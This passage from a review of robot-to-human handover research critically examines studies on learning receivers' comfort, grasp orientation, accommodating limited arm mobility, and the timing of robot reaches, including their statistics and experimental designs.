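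The study has a more basic weakness as a test of learning about posture. The researchers could not measure people's arms accurately during the handovers, so they told the robot only which grip the person had taken. The robot then used an existing model to infer the most likely arm posture for that grip. It could not distinguish a participant who took a grip with a raised elbow from one who took the same grip with the elbow tucked in. Each answer was a choice between two grips, and everything about elbows and shoulders came from a model the researchers had specified in advance, which is the practice they wanted to replace.

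The experiment shows that after only a few handovers, a robot can get better at predicting which grip people will take. It did not test whether a separate cost function for each person predicts better than a single one for everybody. The researchers also did not use the finished cost functions to plan new handovers and ask people whether these were more comfortable.

### When people choose a grasp for another reason

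A robot can predict people's choices correctly and still be wrong about what is comfortable for them. Suppose the person in the one-joint example has a neutral angle of 0, and the robot brings them hot tea every morning. They could take the mug by its side at 0.2 radians or by its handle at 0.9. They take the handle because the side would burn them. The robot assumes they chose only for comfort, so it lowers the probability it gives to a neutral angle of 0 from 50% to 33%. After five mornings, that probability is below 3%.

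More data have made the robot more confident in a false conclusion. The error doesn't show up in its predictions about the mug, because the person keeps taking the handle. But when the robot hands over something else, such as a phone, it might hold it out at 0.9 radians, and the person would have to raise their arm for no reason.

Some of Cakmak's participants twisted their hands to take the upside-down mug, and a robot with Bestick's cost function would also have mistaken the twist for a sign of comfort. People may also avoid a grasp because the hand it requires is holding a phone, or choose one out of habit. Adding a term for the object's use to the cost function would help, but the robot would then need handovers in which use and comfort favour different grasps. If the same person takes a cold mug by its side, for instance, that is evidence that heat explains the other choice.

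A robot can also go wrong by misjudging what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to study this error, with the same formula for noisy choices. A simulated person showed a robot a path across a grid with some lava on it, and the robot inferred what the person valued from false assumptions about which other paths they could have shown. The median loss in performance was zero in every category of error. But the average loss was 2.06 when the robot wrongly assumed that the person could have shown the best path and also overlooked some of the person's real options. When the robot made the same wrong assumption but overlooked none of the real options, the average loss was 0.23. In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

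The one-joint arm can produce the same reversal. Suppose the person's neutral angle is 1, but the armrest of their chair blocks the posture at 0.9 radians and the robot hasn't noticed. They can really take the object only at 0.2 or at −0.3, and they take it at 0.2, which is closer to 1. The robot's belief in 0 then depends on which options it thinks they had:

| Options the robot assumes | Belief in 0 afterwards |
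|---|---|
| 0.2 and −0.3 (correct) | 41% |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 66% |
| 0.2, −0.3 and 0.9 | 57% |

Assuming all three options were available still moves the belief in the wrong direction, but by less than half as much as leaving out −0.3. This fits the advice of Freedman and colleagues that a robot should err towards overestimating how many options people had. They also suggest that robots could watch for implausible combinations of options and choices, and check with the person. In this example, the robot could ask whether anything was in the way.

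### Receivers with limited arm movement

A robot is especially likely to misjudge how someone can take an object if their joints move less than it assumes. Bestick and colleagues expected comfort to differ more among people whose movement is limited by age, injury or disability, but their participants were all under 30. Researchers do not appear to have since tried the method with older or disabled receivers.

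The online survey by Ardón and colleagues shows how much such people's preferences can differ from other people's. Participants chose which of four animations matched their own arm mobility, watched the three handover methods, and picked a favourite.

| Arm mobility | Object 75 cm away | Object 50 cm away | Object close to the hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.5% | 73.7% | 2.8% |
| Medium to high | 23.1% | 65.4% | 11.5% |
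| Low to medium | 7.1% | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Low | 3.2% | 16.1% | 80.7% |

A robot that learned one cost function from everybody would follow the large group with high mobility and hold objects 50 centimetres away, which few people with low mobility wanted. It could avoid much of this error by asking the person one question about their arm, without inferring anything from grasps. However, the percentages for the three groups with reduced mobility fit a total of 71 people, while the listed group sizes add up to 80. The difference of nine equals the number of volunteers the researchers recruited through a Scottish health charity, so the table may leave out the choices of the people whose impairments were best established.

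Studies of real handovers are rarer. In *Hand It Over or Set It Down* (2009), Choi, Chen and colleagues tested a mobile robot with eight patients from a clinic for ALS, a disease that gradually takes away the ability to move. The patients were 37 to 70 years old, averaging about 60, and most had some difficulty moving their arms and fingers. The robot brought each of them a phone, a medicine bottle and a TV remote, sometimes handing over the object and sometimes putting it on a table beside them.

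Delivery to the table succeeded in 97% of 72 attempts and handing over in 78%. Nearly all the failed handovers happened because the robot calculated a handover position that its own arm could not reach. Nine of these failures involved one participant with a large midsection, and the researchers suspect that body size and posture also contributed to the others. A learned measure of comfort would not have helped, because the robot misjudged where people's bodies were before it would have assessed comfort.

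Four of the patients found the handover more comfortable, and the other four the table. Those who favoured the handover said they had to move their arm less. Those who favoured the table liked choosing when and how to pick up the object, and several slid their hand and arm along the surface to reach it. One also chose the table because nine of his handovers had failed. Average satisfaction was close to the top of the scale for both methods, so a robot that learned from those ratings would have missed the preferences patients described in the interviews.

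These patients' reasons show two limits of Bestick's approach. A robot that only holds objects out can't learn that someone would rather have them on a table, because that option is never in the feasible set. Resting an arm on a table also takes far less effort than holding it in the air, but the joint angles may be the same, in which case a cost function based only on angles would assign both postures the same cost.

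Some people without impairments also prefer to have the robot put the object on a table. *Placing Objects on Table Is Preferred over Direct Handovers* (2025) reports that people playing a typing game preferred this to a direct handover and scored better with it. The results slightly favoured the table even when people had nothing else to do.

More recent work on limited movement has focused on what people can do, information a robot needs before it can interpret what they choose to do. In *GRACE*, Liu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that uses a person's scores on two standard clinical tests to predict which shoulder and elbow angles they can reach, so new users don't need a session with motion-tracking equipment. The training data came from 11 people aged 20 to 30 who wore elastic bands to imitate several conditions. An occupational therapist confirmed that the measurements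 resembled those of real patients, but elastic bands do not reproduce pain, fatigue or years of habit, all of which could affect how someone takes an object.

*Active Perception of Upper-Limb Functional Mobility through Human-Robot Handovers* (Semeraro, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Bestick's idea, because its robot also learns through repeated handovers and Bayesian updates. The robot keeps 50 guesses at how severely the person's shoulder and elbow are impaired. After each handover, it compares the person's measured joint angles with the angles expected under each guess. It stops when the estimate settles or after 25 handovers. Measuring the arm removes the main weakness of Bestick's experiment, and the robot can learn even from a failed reach.

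The researchers report that the robot estimated the impairments accurately, but the physical test involved one healthy 32-year-old man, who wore a harness to restrict his elbow. The person also has to keep their body still and move only their arm, because leaning forward, as people with a stiff arm do in everyday life, would hide the limitation. Up to 25 handovers, some of them out of reach, could tire someone with a real injury.

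Knowing a person's limits can make handovers easier. *Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (Lagomarsino and Tassi, 2025) describes a study in which ten healthy people took objects while a rigid attachment locked their elbow or wrist. When the robot offered objects where a standard posture score recommends for an unimpaired arm, people with a locked elbow twisted their trunk, raised their shoulder or stepped back. The researchers had told the robot which joint was locked, and planning around that joint significantly reduced these movements. For seated people with a locked wrist, it also worked better than offering the object at the nearest feasible point to the hand, so a short reach is not always easy. Participants reported less physical demand and effort with the adapted handovers.

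Lagomarsino and Tassi also question whether a robot should always spare an impaired arm. People who can avoid using a weak arm may gradually stop using it, which makes the impairment worse. Their robot limits the movement of impaired joints according to severity but still encourages people to use the movement they have left. This may conflict with what people like those in Ardón's survey want, since most of them preferred to have the object brought close to their hand. A robot that learned comfort only from people's grasps would learn that they avoid the weak arm and make it easier for them to keep avoiding it.

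## Predicting which way round the receiver wants the object

Which way round a receiver wants an object depends on what they will do with it next, as well as on which arm posture is comfortable. Someone about to drive a screw wants the screwdriver's handle in their palm and the tip pointing away, but someone who is only putting it in a drawer may not mind. A claw hammer's head has to face one way to strike a nail and the other way to pull one out. The robot therefore needs to know the next task and predict how this particular person will hold the object for it. Most systems base that prediction on how other people hold things.

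Human givers are an imperfect model because they do not always hand over an object the way the receiver would have chosen. They do often leave the handle free for the receiver, and Cini, Ortenzi and colleagues (2019) found that they tend to hold the object by its working end. In *Studying How Object Handoff Orientations Relate to Subject Preferences on Handover* (2023), 32 people formed 96 different pairs and passed each other 204 objects. After the giver had handed over an object in their own way, both people rated their comfort and said whether they agreed with the location of the handover. The receiver then demonstrated the handover they would have preferred.

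The demonstration is the most useful part of the design because it can show an orientation that the giver never considered, whereas a receiver's grasp shows only the best of what the giver offered. However, Banerjee and Banerjee (2022), in *Using Multi-Modal Data to Enable Learning-Based Awareness of Human Grasp Preferences*, explain that the two people swapped roles for the demonstration, so the receiver's comfort as a giver may have influenced the pose. They also describe sessions of 16 handovers, which is only seven or eight per object.

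In *Markerless Multimodal Human-Object-Human Handover Dataset with Large Object Count*, another study from the same university, Wiederhold, Megyeri and colleagues (2023) recorded 20 pairs passing 136 objects in 2,720 handovers. Giver and receiver each rated their own comfort on a seven-point scale, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The researchers call this high, but it means one person's rating accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other's. Most ratings were near the comfortable end of the scale, which may have lowered the correlation. The receivers only put each object down on the table, so their ratings don't show whether it arrived ready for use.

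In *Characterization of handover orientations used by humans*, Chan, Pan and colleagues (2015) compared natural handovers of 20 common objects with giver-centred and receiver-centred ones. For some objects, the natural orientation differed from the receiver-centred one, so a robot that copies human givers may learn what suits givers rather than receivers. Chan, Pan and colleagues (2019) released the recordings, separated by condition, as *Handover Orientation and Motion Capture Dataset*, so a robot could learn from the receiver-centred handovers alone.

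### Other people's grasps as a stand-in

Another approach is to ignore givers and look at how people hold an object when they use it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ContactHandover*, took this approach with an existing collection of thermal images that show where 50 people touched each of 27 household objects. They trained a neural network to predict from an object's shape which parts of its surface a hand would touch. The robot then scores each way it could grip the object:

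score = 0.5 × (confidence that the grip will hold) − 0.5 × (share of the predicted contact points that the gripper blocks)

Suppose the robot could grip a hammer by the handle with a confidence of 0.9, blocking 60% of the contact points, or by the head with a confidence of 0.7, blocking none. The handle scores 0.15 and the head 0.35, so the robot grips the head. It next chooses a location that puts little strain on the receiver's arm. It then compares orientations in steps of 45 degrees and picks the one that brings the contact points closest to the receiver's eyes, which usually turns the handle towards the receiver.

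Wang and colleagues tested the system in simulation. A handover succeeded if more than half of the contact area was visible to the simulated receiver and more than half was within reach. They also removed parts of the system to see how much each one contributed:

| Robot's grip | Object's orientation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids contact points | Chosen | 68.5% |
| Ignores contact points | Chosen | 63.0% |
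| Avoids contact points | Random | 51.1% |
| Ignores contact points | Random | 50.0% |

Leaving the handle free helped by 5.5 percentage points when the robot also chose the orientation. It helped by only 1.1 points when the orientation was random and the free handle could point back at the robot, where it is not much use to the receiver.

These results are weak evidence of what receivers want, because no receivers took part. The researchers also scored the system on the same 27 objects and the same people's contact maps that they had used to train it. The test therefore shows that the robot can present the parts those people touched, but only for a typical person, because the researchers used the median score across the 50 maps. A handover could count as a success even if it scored badly on almost half the maps.

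Treating these grasps as the receiver's wishes has more basic problems. The 50 people did not have to share the object with a gripper, and they may differ from the receiver. The survey by Ardón and colleagues showed that people with limited arm movement can want quite different handovers from the majority. The network also takes only the object's shape as input, so it treats a full mug like an empty one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and suggest keeping a container of water upright, the orientation people also tended to prefer on a screen.

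Combining many people's grasps can also produce a pattern that suits nobody. If half of them hold a mug by the handle and half around the body, the averaged map marks both places, leaving the robot nowhere to grip. Wang and colleagues group neighbouring contact points and consider only the largest group. With binoculars, for instance, the robot offers one side and ignores the other. It still makes only one prediction per object, regardless of what the receiver intends to do.

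A robot can avoid much of this guesswork if the person tells it which part they want to hold. Chen, Avula and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects*, built a system that accepts such requests. If the person names only the object, the system predicts how a hand would hold it and keeps the gripper away from that part. The robot's grip was suitable in 76% of cases when the system had to predict the person's grip, and in 92% when the person had said which part they or the robot should hold. A full handover took about 43 seconds when the person named a part and 55 when they didn't, because predicting their grip was slow.

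The comparison is slightly unfair because the two cases used different criteria. A grip counted as suitable if it followed the stated preference or, when none was stated, if it left free the area where people conventionally hold the object. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower figure for prediction mainly to their hand predictor, which often disagreed with those conventions, so a better predictor might narrow the gap.

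Requests can also be ambiguous. The system interprets "Give me the knife by its handle" to mean that the person wants the handle, but it could equally mean that the robot should hold the handle. The robot always delivered to the same fixed pose near the person, so the request determined which part was free but not which way it faced. Ten people who tried the complete system gave it average ratings above 4 on everything except speed, but they had no other system to compare it with.

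### Matching a generated hand to a real one

People don't always say what they want, and may not have thought about it. In a questionnaire reported in *Givers & Receivers perceive handover tasks differently* (2017), 48% of givers said they had chosen the handover location by looking at their partner's hand, and 48% of receivers said it had happened automatically. A robot could also look at the person's hand to try to work out how they mean to hold the object.

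GENESIS-Handover, the system in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, does this by first generating several possible grasps and then choosing among them:

1. The robot photographs the object and receives its name and the task, such as driving a screw. A language model writes short descriptions of different ways to hold the object for that task.
2. For each description, an image generator produces a picture of a right hand using the object.
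3. Other programs estimate the hand's joint positions in the picture and how far each surface is from the camera. The hand provides the scale.
4. A program fits a three-dimensional model of the real object to the one in the picture. This gives the object's position and orientation relative to the hand.
5. When the handover begins, the robot's camera looks at the receiver's hand, and the robot selects the generated hand whose joints match it best.
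6. The robot moves the object to where it would sit in the receiver's hand if they held it as in the picture. It keeps that choice of grasp but updates the target as the hand moves.

The match in the fifth step depends on a simple sum:

mismatch = sum, over all joints, of (distance between the joint in the generated hand and the same joint in the receiver's hand)²

The program measures joint positions relative to the wrist, so the sum compares the shapes of the two hands, not their locations in the room. This lets the robot distinguish a hand with fingers hooked for a mug's handle from one curved to go around the mug's body. But people may form the same hand shape to hold a hammer near the head for control or near the end for force, and the robot can't use the sum to distinguish these grips.

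The researchers checked the generated hands against recordings of real people holding 12 objects. A generated hand was typically within 15 millimetres of the most similar real one. The generated hands covered the range of human grasps well for hammers and knives but less well for apples, cups and wine glasses, which people can hold in many ways. In a larger set of 140 generated grasps, 16 were unusable. Twelve of these came from the fourth step, mostly because the program could not tell the ends of an object apart. It sometimes turned phones, bottles and staplers by 180 degrees, which is the kind of error the system is meant to prevent.

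### Twelve people and five tasks

Twelve people then took a mug, a ladle, a screwdriver, a hammer and a paintbrush from a four-legged robot with an arm, once with GENESIS-Handover and once with an earlier system, AFT-Handover, for a total of 60 handovers per method. AFT-Handover predicts a single region where people would hold the object and turns the object accordingly. Both systems used the same programs to grip the object and plan movements. The researchers watched video of each handover, without knowing which method the robot had used, and classified it by how much the person had to adjust before starting the task.

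| Adjustment before use | GENESIS-Handover | AFT-Handover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 |
| Small change of grip or hand pose | 30 | 28 |
| New grip or noticeable arm movement | 11 | 21 |
| Failure | 3 | 5 |

GENESIS-Handover had 2.67 times as many handovers that needed no adjustment. This is a clear improvement, but in 44 of 60 handovers people still had to adjust the object or could not use it at all. Ten of the 12 participants (83.3%) thought GENESIS-Handover understood the task better, a split unlikely by chance (p = .039). The researchers describe the 83.3% as an improvement in perceived understanding, but it is the share of participants who favoured the system and doesn't measure the size of any improvement.

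People's preferences were less clear. Eight of the 12 preferred GENESIS-Handover overall, but a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time if nobody had a real preference. Ratings of comfort and safety, timing, predictability and the robot's choice of grip did not differ significantly. The two methods shared programs for gripping and movement, so this is unsurprising, but 12 people are too few to show that the methods felt the same. Ratings of how ready each object was for use differed significantly only for the paintbrush. With five objects tested, at least one would show such a difference by chance about 23% of the time.

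The mug had the lowest ratings. Even when the handle was accessible, the robot sometimes held the mug upside down, and one participant took this as a sign that it had not understood the task. The planner in Cakmak's experiment had made the same mistake fifteen years earlier. GENESIS-Handover starts from pictures of people using the object, but it positions the mug relative to the receiver's hand and has no rule about which way is up, so the mug can be tilted if the hand is tilted.

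It is also unclear how much the robot gained from looking at the hand. In a separate analysis, the researchers gave it ten generated grasps to choose from and checked its choice against the grasp people finally used. They could do this for only 37 of 85 recorded handovers, because in the rest the camera could not see the hand at the moment of transfer. The robot picked the best available grasp just under half the time, compared with one time in ten for a random choice. It never picked the best grasp for the mug. In one case, the receiver looked ready to grip the mug's body but then took the handle.

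In the comparison with AFT-Handover, the robot chose between only two generated grasps, to keep computing times similar. The study did not test a version that chose between them at random or generated just one. The better results may therefore come mostly from having a picture of the object in use, and less from matching the receiver's hand.

### Four methods and a hand that keeps still

Comparisons between handover systems are hard to interpret when each group tests its own system on different objects. Zhang and colleagues built R2HandoverSim so that researchers could test them all on the same 16 objects. In the simulator, the object has to reach a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, centred 12 centimetres in front of the motionless hand's palm, without the robot touching the hand. Their four methods choose the object's orientation in different ways:

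- Handover-VA turns the handle towards the receiver by a fixed rule. It comes from Lehotsky, Christensen and Chrysostomou (2023), in *Optimizing Robot-to-Human Object Handovers using Vision-based Affordance Information*.
- FC-Handover predicts how a hand would hold the object and puts the gripper on the opposite side.
- Contact-Handover predicts contact points, as in the system by Wang and colleagues, and chooses the orientation with the lowest collision cost.
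- Intent-Handover generates a hand and object together from a written instruction, such as one to hand over a screwdriver's handle.

Contact-Handover touched the simulated hand less often than any other method (in 3.6% of trials), but the people who tried it rated it the least safe (2.4 out of 5). Zhang and colleagues conclude that geometric safety differs from how safe a handover feels, and they attribute the low rating to grips that intruded on the part of the object the receiver needed.

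This explanation is plausible, but failed transfers could account for the same ratings. Each person rated a method only after taking five objects with it. On average, people saw between one and two failures with Intent-Handover, the most successful method on the real robot, and slightly more than two with Contact-Handover, the least successful. Across all four methods, the comfort and safety ratings follow the order of success on the real robot, which would happen by chance one time in 24. People may have felt unsafe because objects slipped or the robot kept failing, rather than because they disliked how it held things.

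The two explanations overlap, because an intrusive grip can also cause a failure. Ratings after every trial would help separate them. If people still rated Contact-Handover as unsafe after successful transfers, its grip or movement would be the more likely cause. A single rating per method can't show this, and one bad aspect of a handover may affect how people rate the others. In the experiment by Biagi and colleagues, participants rated the gripper's reliability at 3.86 when the robot adapted to their hand and 2.93 when it did not, although the robot was the same.

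The simulated and real results also reflect different behaviour. In the simulator, the method had exact information about the object, and the object could not slip once the gripper had closed on it. On the real robot, sensor errors changed which grips it chose. An experiment comparing contact with how safe people felt would have to count how often the robot touched people's hands in the trials they rated. Contact-Handover's low rate of simulated contact is partly due to this version choosing orientations to avoid collisions. The original system by Wang and colleagues instead brings the contact points towards the receiver's eyes, so the low ratings are not a fair test of how it turns objects.

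Handover-VA succeeded more often than Contact-Handover but was rated less natural (2.5 against 2.9), so the naturalness ratings may be more informative about orientation. Intent-Handover came first on every rating, but it resembles a system that the same four researchers had published in 2025, and they may have been better at setting it up than the other three systems.

### When receivers make up for a bad presentation

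Receivers who turn their wrists to suit the robot can hide its errors, which may be why most of the methods did better with people than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues measured this gain against a simulated average that gives equal weight to objects that have to arrive a particular way round and objects that do not. But each participant took three of the first kind and two of the second. Weighting the simulated results to match gives a fairer comparison:

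| Method | Simulated success, reweighted | Real success | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover-VA | 49.3% | 60.0% | +10.7 |
| FC-Handover | 57.4% | 63.3% | +5.9 |
| Intent-Handover | 67.5% | 73.3% | +5.8 |
| Contact-Handover | 64.0% | 56.7% | −7.3 |

Handover-VA improved the most between the simulator and the laboratory tests with real people, who also found it the least natural. Both results would make sense if the receivers were correcting its orientations. The improvement is only a rough measure of their help, since the simulator and the laboratory differ in other ways. Contact-Handover's receivers presumably helped too, but not enough to make up for its sensor errors.

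Timing the handover would not have revealed the problem. Real handovers took 3.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than simulated ones, partly because people needed time to look at the object, turn their wrists and close their hands. The increase was smallest for Handover-VA, the method that Zhang and colleagues criticise for making people turn their wrists.

The GENESIS-Handover experiment gives a clearer example, because the researchers recorded the receivers' adjustments. People were able to use the object about equally often with both methods, with 57 successes out of 60 for GENESIS-Handover and 55 for AFT-Handover, but the methods differed in how much work the receiver did. The researchers suggest that people in a short trial adapt to a robot without noticing, which could explain why the difference in adjustments was larger than the difference in preference. They expect the extra work to matter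 more in repetitive tasks.

Even in a short experiment, Biagi and colleagues found that participants reported a higher average workload with the fixed pose (44.0) than with the adaptive one (36.3). The researchers attribute the difference to the extra changes of posture and grip that the fixed pose required. People may also get better at such adjustments, as they did over four handovers of a cup in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, so a robot's success rate could rise while it keeps making the same errors.

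Any robot that treats the receiver's hand shape as a sign of what they want may be misled if the receiver is adapting to the robot's grip. GENESIS-Handover observes the hand after the robot has picked up the object and come close, when the person can already see how the gripper is holding it. The researchers found that hand shapes changed little from then until the grasp, and they interpret this as a stable intention. But a receiver who sees that the gripper covers the handle may already have prepared their hand for another part. An experimenter could distinguish intention from adaptation by asking people to shape their hand for the task before the robot picks anything up.

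A robot could also learn from how the receiver handles the object after the transfer. If someone takes a hammer and turns it halfway round before striking a nail, the robot can infer from the turn how it should have presented the hammer. A camera would have to follow the object until the person starts using it.

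## Timing the reach, and how receivers change with practice

A handover can be awkward even when the object is the right way round, because the receiver is busy or has been waiting with an outstretched hand. The best moment to reach is hard to learn from people because they adjust to the robot's pace, sometimes after a single handover. Their later behaviour may therefore reflect what they have got used to more than what they wanted.

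### Reaching for a bottle at five different times

In *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly the best moment for the robot to respond. In their experiment the person handed a bottle to the robot, the reverse of most studies described so far. The robot had to recognise the handover from the person's movements, and the researchers varied how soon it responded.

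They trained a neural network for this on 1,200 handovers from the recordings of human pairs that Chan, Pan and colleagues released in 2019. The network receives the positions of eight points on the giver's upper body over about 0.3 seconds. It links the points in a graph, so it can use how the hand moves relative to the shoulder as well as each point's path. The researchers gave the last 1.5 seconds before each transfer a separate label so the network would learn to recognize an approaching handover.

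The network classified 92.78% of test poses correctly, but it may be less accurate on a new person's poses. The researchers describe dividing the data by pose, not by person, and they had added rotated and resampled copies of the recordings, so similar moments from one handover could have ended up in both the training and the test data. The recordings also contained only handovers, so the network could not learn how handing over a bottle differs from, say, lifting it to drink. Leusmann and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which probably mattered little in their experiment because people had nothing else to do with the bottles.

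Twenty people aged 18 to 37 took part, nearly all of them students. After a two-second chime, they picked up a one-litre bottle and held it out. The robot arm moved to a fixed position, took the bottle and put it on another table. There were five timings, with the arm beginning to move on average 2.4, 3.3, 4.2, 5.2 or 6.0 seconds after the chime. Each person did four handovers in a row with the same timing and then filled in a questionnaire. They went through all five timings twice, making 800 handovers in total.

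In each questionnaire, people rated the timing on a scale from too early to too late, with "right time" in the middle. The researchers fitted a straight line to the 200 ratings. It crossed "right time" at 3.38 seconds, which they report as the preferred reaction time.

### What the 3.38 seconds depend on

The 3.38 seconds are counted from the chime, so they include the time people took to react to the sound, reach for the bottle and lift it. Leusmann and colleagues write that by then people were typically already moving the bottle towards the robot. If the bottle had stood farther away, the same preference would have given a longer time. A robot in a kitchen has no chime to count from, so it is more useful to know that people liked the robot to start moving while their own arm was still moving towards it.

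Times from different experiments are not always comparable, because they can measure different intervals. *Object Transfer Point Estimation for Prompt Human to Robot Handovers* (Nemlekar, 2019) describes a nursing robot whose response time of about 3.1 seconds covers its whole reach and grasp. In the bottle experiment, the arm had only just started to move after 3.38 seconds and needed another 4.62 to complete the handover. Leusmann and colleagues also contrast their result with 429 to 626 milliseconds, the preferred range they cite from Controzzi's experiment with people as receivers. They suggest that the robot's speed and path, or a giver's concern for safety, may explain the difference. But Controzzi varied how a robotic hand released an object that the person was already touching, so the two experiments started timing at different events.

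The best time to start may also depend on the arm's speed. The arm made the same movement at the same speed every time, so when it set off earlier it also arrived earlier, and the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered to people. Those who called it late may have disliked seeing it stand still, or they may have disliked holding out a bottle until it came. A faster arm that made the same movement in 2 seconds should still start at 3.38 seconds if people care about when it sets off, but at 6 seconds if they care about when it arrives.

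The estimate is also imprecise. Timing accounted for only 28% of the variation in the ratings, and the researchers give no margin of error for the point where the line crosses "right time". Ratings did not differ significantly between the settings that averaged 3.3 and 4.2 seconds. The questionnaire covered six other qualities, including warmth, competence and trust. Curves fitted to these peaked between 3.33 and 4.65 seconds, and Leusmann and colleagues suggest that designers choose within this range according to which quality they value most. However, only competence and trust varied significantly with timing. Warmth hardly varied, so the position of its peak means little.

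### Waiting for a busy receiver

A fixed reaction time doesn't adjust to how ready the other person is. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu (2015), in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, studied what givers do when the receiver is busy. They watched eight pairs unload a dish rack. One person passed plates and cups to the other, who put them on a shelf. In one version, the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on the shelf. When the receiver had this extra task, givers slowed their hands and sometimes stopped. In 96 trials with the extra task, they paused 79 times, most often (35 times) while holding the next dish in front of their own body. They waited with the dish already held out only three times.

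The researchers programmed a robot arm to do the same. A depth camera tracked the receiver's joints, and a program used the receiver's hand speed, arm extension and closeness to the robot to find the 35 most similar moments in the human recordings. It then took a majority vote among those moments on what the receiver was doing, such as taking a dish or putting it away. In tests on the human pairs, the program was right 85% of the time, or 92% when it skipped doubtful cases. Receivers without an extra task had needed 1.36 seconds on average to draw in a dish and place it. If someone took longer, the robot slowed down, then stopped at its waiting position until they had finished.

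In the main experiment, 24 people received dishes from this adaptive robot and from two simpler versions. The proactive version fetched the next dish and held it out regardless of what the person was doing. The reactive version fetched the next dish only after the person had dealt with the last one. In half the rounds, people had to solve an arithmetic problem attached to each dish to find out where it belonged.

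Without the arithmetic, the three versions did not differ in team performance or people's ratings. People could put a dish away faster than the arm could bring the next one, so the robot rarely had to wait. With the arithmetic, teams finished soonest and were idle least with the proactive robot, then the adaptive one, then the reactive one. But people rated the proactive robot as less fluent, intelligent, aware and patient than the other two, which they rated about equally. One participant described working on a problem with a plate in hand and "feeling like I have to pick up the next plate". Another found the reactive robot "almost too slow".

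The adaptive robot therefore recovered some of the lost speed without putting the same pressure on people. The size of the proactive robot's speed advantage is less certain, because the researchers did not compare how many problems people solved correctly. People could also mark a problem as one they could not answer, so part of the advantage may have come from people hurrying or giving up.

Roboticists often use idle time to measure how fluent teamwork is. A robot that learned to minimise it would have chosen the proactive strategy, which people found the least fluent. The adaptive robot did not learn what any individual wanted either. Its limit of 1.36 seconds came from other people's average, so it would treat someone who works slowly as if they were busy.

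### A quarter of a second, and a glance

Researchers can't easily tell whether people ever want a robot to wait if the robot is always slower than they are. Pan, Knoop and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Handovers with a Robot Character*, built one that could react as quickly as a person. The robot was an arm with a soft five-fingered hand, a shirt and a cartoon bear's head. Eighteen Disney employees gave it a large ring and took it back four times in each of nine conditions, which combined three speeds with three delays. The delays were 0.03 seconds, the fastest the system could react; 0.25 seconds, close to a human reaction time; and 0.75 seconds.

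On a seven-point scale, people rated the robot a third of a point warmer with the middle delay, a quarter of a second, than with the longest. They found it about a quarter of a point more discomforting with the shortest delay than with either of the others, and about 0.4 points more discomforting with the fastest movement than with the slowest. The labels for the shortest and longest delays seem to be swapped in the published table of averages, because the differences match the text only if the labels are switched. With either labeling, the middle delay has the best average for both warmth and discomfort.

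These effects are small, and it is unclear what people were responding to. The delay postponed the robot's reach when it received the ring, and the opening of its hand when it gave the ring back. People gave one set of ratings for both directions, so the delay may have helped in only one of them. The questionnaire's measure of warmth also includes words such as "happy" and "compassionate", which suit a cartoon bear better than a robot that passes tools. The researchers did not ask people which version they would rather use.

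A robot giver can also influence when people reach without changing how its arm moves. Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, had a robot hand water bottles to people at a university orientation event and analysed the results from 96 of them. The arm always took about 2 seconds to reach the handover position. When the robot kept its head pointed at the ground, people reached for the bottle after 2.54 seconds on average. When it turned its head towards the handover position, they reached after 1.91 seconds, before the arm had stopped.

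In a third version, the robot looked at that place and then up at the person's face. People reached after 2.26 seconds, not significantly faster or slower than in the other two versions. But when people compared this version with the one that produced the fastest reaches, 21 of 32 preferred the look at the face. This is slight evidence, since a split at least this uneven would occur 11% of the time if nobody had a real preference. *Impacts of Robot Head Gaze on Robot-to-Human Handovers* (2015) adds some support, because receivers in that research found the robot more likeable when it looked at their face. If the preference is real, a robot that treated a quick reach as approval would choose the gaze people like less.

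### What people learn from the robot

Moon and colleagues compared only people's first reaches, because practice had already affected the second. After receiving a single bottle from the robot, people reached significantly earlier the next time. They were also more likely to say the second handover had the clearer timing, whichever gaze they had seen, so practice probably changed how they judged the robot too.

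*How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023) followed such changes over eight handovers. None of the 68 participants had physically interacted with the robot before. They filled a shelf together with the robot, which the researchers had programmed to fail with certain objects. After some of these failures, the robot held the object out in a fixed pose and asked the person to take it back. It opened its gripper when it sensed a pull of 3 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 grams. If the person didn't pull that hard, the robot let go 10 seconds after the request.

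Some people pulled the object free within 3 seconds of touching it. Others held it cautiously at first and pulled harder when nothing happened. A third group held on but didn't pull hard enough before the 10 seconds were up, and some of them told the robot to let go. The researchers recorded whether people switched between these behaviours, and between using one hand and two.

| Change over the eight handovers | People (of 68) | Share |
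|---|---|---|
| Between pulling and waiting for the timed release | 27 | 40% |
| Between pulling quickly and pulling slowly | 17 | 25% |
| Only between one hand and two | 4 | 6% |
| None | 20 | 29% |

Khanna and colleagues conclude that people adapt to the robot. This is likely, but the counts alone do not establish it, because they do not show the direction of change. Someone who began by waiting and learned to pull is counted the same as someone who stopped pulling. The objects and the robot's failures also varied, and the robot explained its failures in more detail in some rounds than in others, so people had other reasons to behave differently. The study had no comparison group for whom these things stayed the same.

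The release rule may also have taught people different lessons. Those who pulled learned that pulling worked, but the gripper also opened for those who waited, so they may never have discovered that pulling was faster. Anyone who had told the robot to let go just before the gripper opened could easily conclude that it had obeyed.

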